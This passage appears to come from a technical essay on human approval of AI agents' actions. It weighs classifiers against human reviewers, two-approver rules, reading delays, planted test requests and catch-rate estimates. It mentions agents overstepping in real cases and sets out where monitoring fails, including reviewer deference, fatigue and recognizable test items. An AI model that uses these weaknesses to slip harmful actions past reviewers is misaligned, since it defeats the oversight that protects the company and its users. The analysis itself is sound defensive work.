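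Whether the classifier should block a call or refer it to a person depends on how well the person catches harmful calls. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage, which missed 6.6% of 52 real cases where an agent overstepped and flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged calls, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If a person replaced the second stage, about 93 of every 100 harmful calls would reach them. The person would stop 13 at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, or 56 at the 60% rate in Yan's study. The two-stage classifier stops 83, so the person would have to catch 89% of the referred calls to do as well.

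These rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only rough. People may also read more carefully when a classifier has flagged a request as suspicious. But in Yan's study, participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions after a model had cleared most of the routine ones.

A better division would let the classifier's clear refusals stand and ask a person only about cases that depend on what the user wants, where the classifier is weakest. Anthropic has partly done this. Its August 2026 post describes "hard denies" for actions the classifier never approves, such as sending secrets outside. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

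The order in which cases go to people matters too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### Two approvers

A company can require two different people to approve:

∃p ∃q (p ≠ q ∧ O confirm(a, r, p) ∧ O confirm(a, r, q))

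where confirm(a, r, p) means that person p approved. A harmful payment now goes out only if both people miss it. If each catches a share c and they judge independently, together they catch 1 − (1 − c)². But the second person may see the first approval and add their own without looking. If this happens with probability d, the pair catches c + (1 − c)(1 − d)c.

| Catch rate of one person | Independent | Second defers half the time | Second always defers |
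|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 17% | 31% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 60% |

Knowing that a colleague will also check may make both people less careful. If this cut each tester's catch rate from 13.6% to 7%, two testers together would catch no more than one tester does alone at the original rate. The rule also doubles the number of requests. Two officers who share 60 payments a day see 30 each, but 60 each if both must approve every payment.

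The software can reduce deference by hiding the first decision until the second person has answered. It can also give the two people different tasks, so that one checks the payment against the invoice and the other checks it against the delivery records. Officers who talk to each other can still defer. The nearest evidence on independence comes from the tester study, where the second reviewer, a classifier, tended to miss the same commands as the people.

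### A minimum reading time

A delay adds a condition on the decision:

G(confirm(a, r) → ¬O≤10s shown(r, R(a)))

The officer cannot approve a request until its card has been on the screen for ten seconds. At 60 requests a day, the delay totals ten minutes. It prevents reflex clicks, but the officer can do something else while waiting.

Longer reviews are not reliably better either. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who read the chronological log took longer and approved more unsafe requests than those who used the ledger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, and they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

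A stronger condition requires an answer that depends on the content. Making the officer type the last four digits of the account shows that someone read them, but the officer can copy 3095 from the card without checking that it is right. The company could instead leave the account off the card and ask the officer to type it from the supplier's signed contract. The software would then compare it with the account in the call, so a careless officer could not approve a wrong account by clicking. This takes longer, leaves one field off the card, and works only where an independent document exists.

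### Planted test requests

A company can plant requests to measure whether officers notice harmful ones, which none of these conditions measures. The software occasionally shows an officer a request that the company knows to be bad and records the answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting artificial failures and replays of near misses into the approval stream, and tracking the detection rate, how long requests have waited, and the time per decision. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

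The rule needs two new conditions:

G(exec(a, r) → ¬planted(r))

G(exec(a, r) → current(p))

The first rule ensures that a test never runs, even if the officer approves it. In the second rule, p is the approver, and current(p) is true if p's catch rate on recent tests is above a set minimum. An officer whose rate falls below the minimum loses the authority to approve until a new round of tests.

This condition is much harder to satisfy without attention, but it can still mislead in three ways. An officer who refuses everything scores 100%, so the company also has to measure how many good requests the officer approves. Officers may learn to recognize the tests, for example if every test uses an invented supplier. Tests also make bad requests more common. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the company plants one among every 60, the officer sees bad requests about 17 times as often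 as before. This may improve attention, but the measured rate then applies only while the testing continues.

It also takes time to collect enough tests for a precise estimate. One test per working day gives about 20 a month for each officer. If the officer refuses 12 of them, the estimated refusal rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. Even refusing all 20 shows only that the true rate is probably above 86%.

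### Replacing "a person approved" with a number

With a measured catch rate, a company can state what its approvals achieve. If H harmful calls reach an officer who catches a share c of them, then

expected harmful executions = H × (1 − c)

This equation holds partly because of the formal rule. Binding and single use ensure that each missed request leads to at most one execution of the call the officer saw. With a grant, one miss can lead to as many executions as the grant allows. Harmful calls that skip the officer because of a threshold or a classifier's approval have a catch rate of zero unless something else checks them.

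This puts the remedies on one scale. The table assumes 100 harmful calls.

| Rule | Harmful calls an officer sees | Catch rate | Expected harmful executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, after 50 or more prompts | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| Ask about everything, early in a session | 100 | 17% | 83 |
| Threshold that exempts 20 of the harmful calls, early in a session | 80 | 17% | 86 |
| Two independent officers, early in a session | 100 | 31% | 69 |
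| Ask about everything, at the rate in Yan's study | 100 | 60% | 40 |

The threshold in the third row does no better than the testers did overall, even assuming every officer stays at the early-session rate. It may still be worthwhile, since the 20 exempt calls are the cheap ones. A company that cares about money should add up the costs of the harmful calls instead of counting them.

H is unknown, but the company can estimate it from the harmful requests that officers did refuse. Suppose officers refused 18 of 30 planted payments in September 2026, a catch rate of 60%, and also refused nine real harmful payments over the year. At that rate, about 15 real harmful payments reached them, and they approved about six. The company could then claim that "based on tests in September 2026, we expect about six harmful payments a year to pass review." The interval around 60% runs from 42% to 75%, so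 with 15 harmful requests the figure could be from four to nine.

The claim needs a date because the catch rate was measured with particular officers, cards and kinds of request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises repeating an evaluation whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, and the same advice applies to the catch rate. An auditor can also test the claim against the year's bank statements. If they contain 12 harmful payments that officers approved, the planted requests were probably easier to spot than the real ones.
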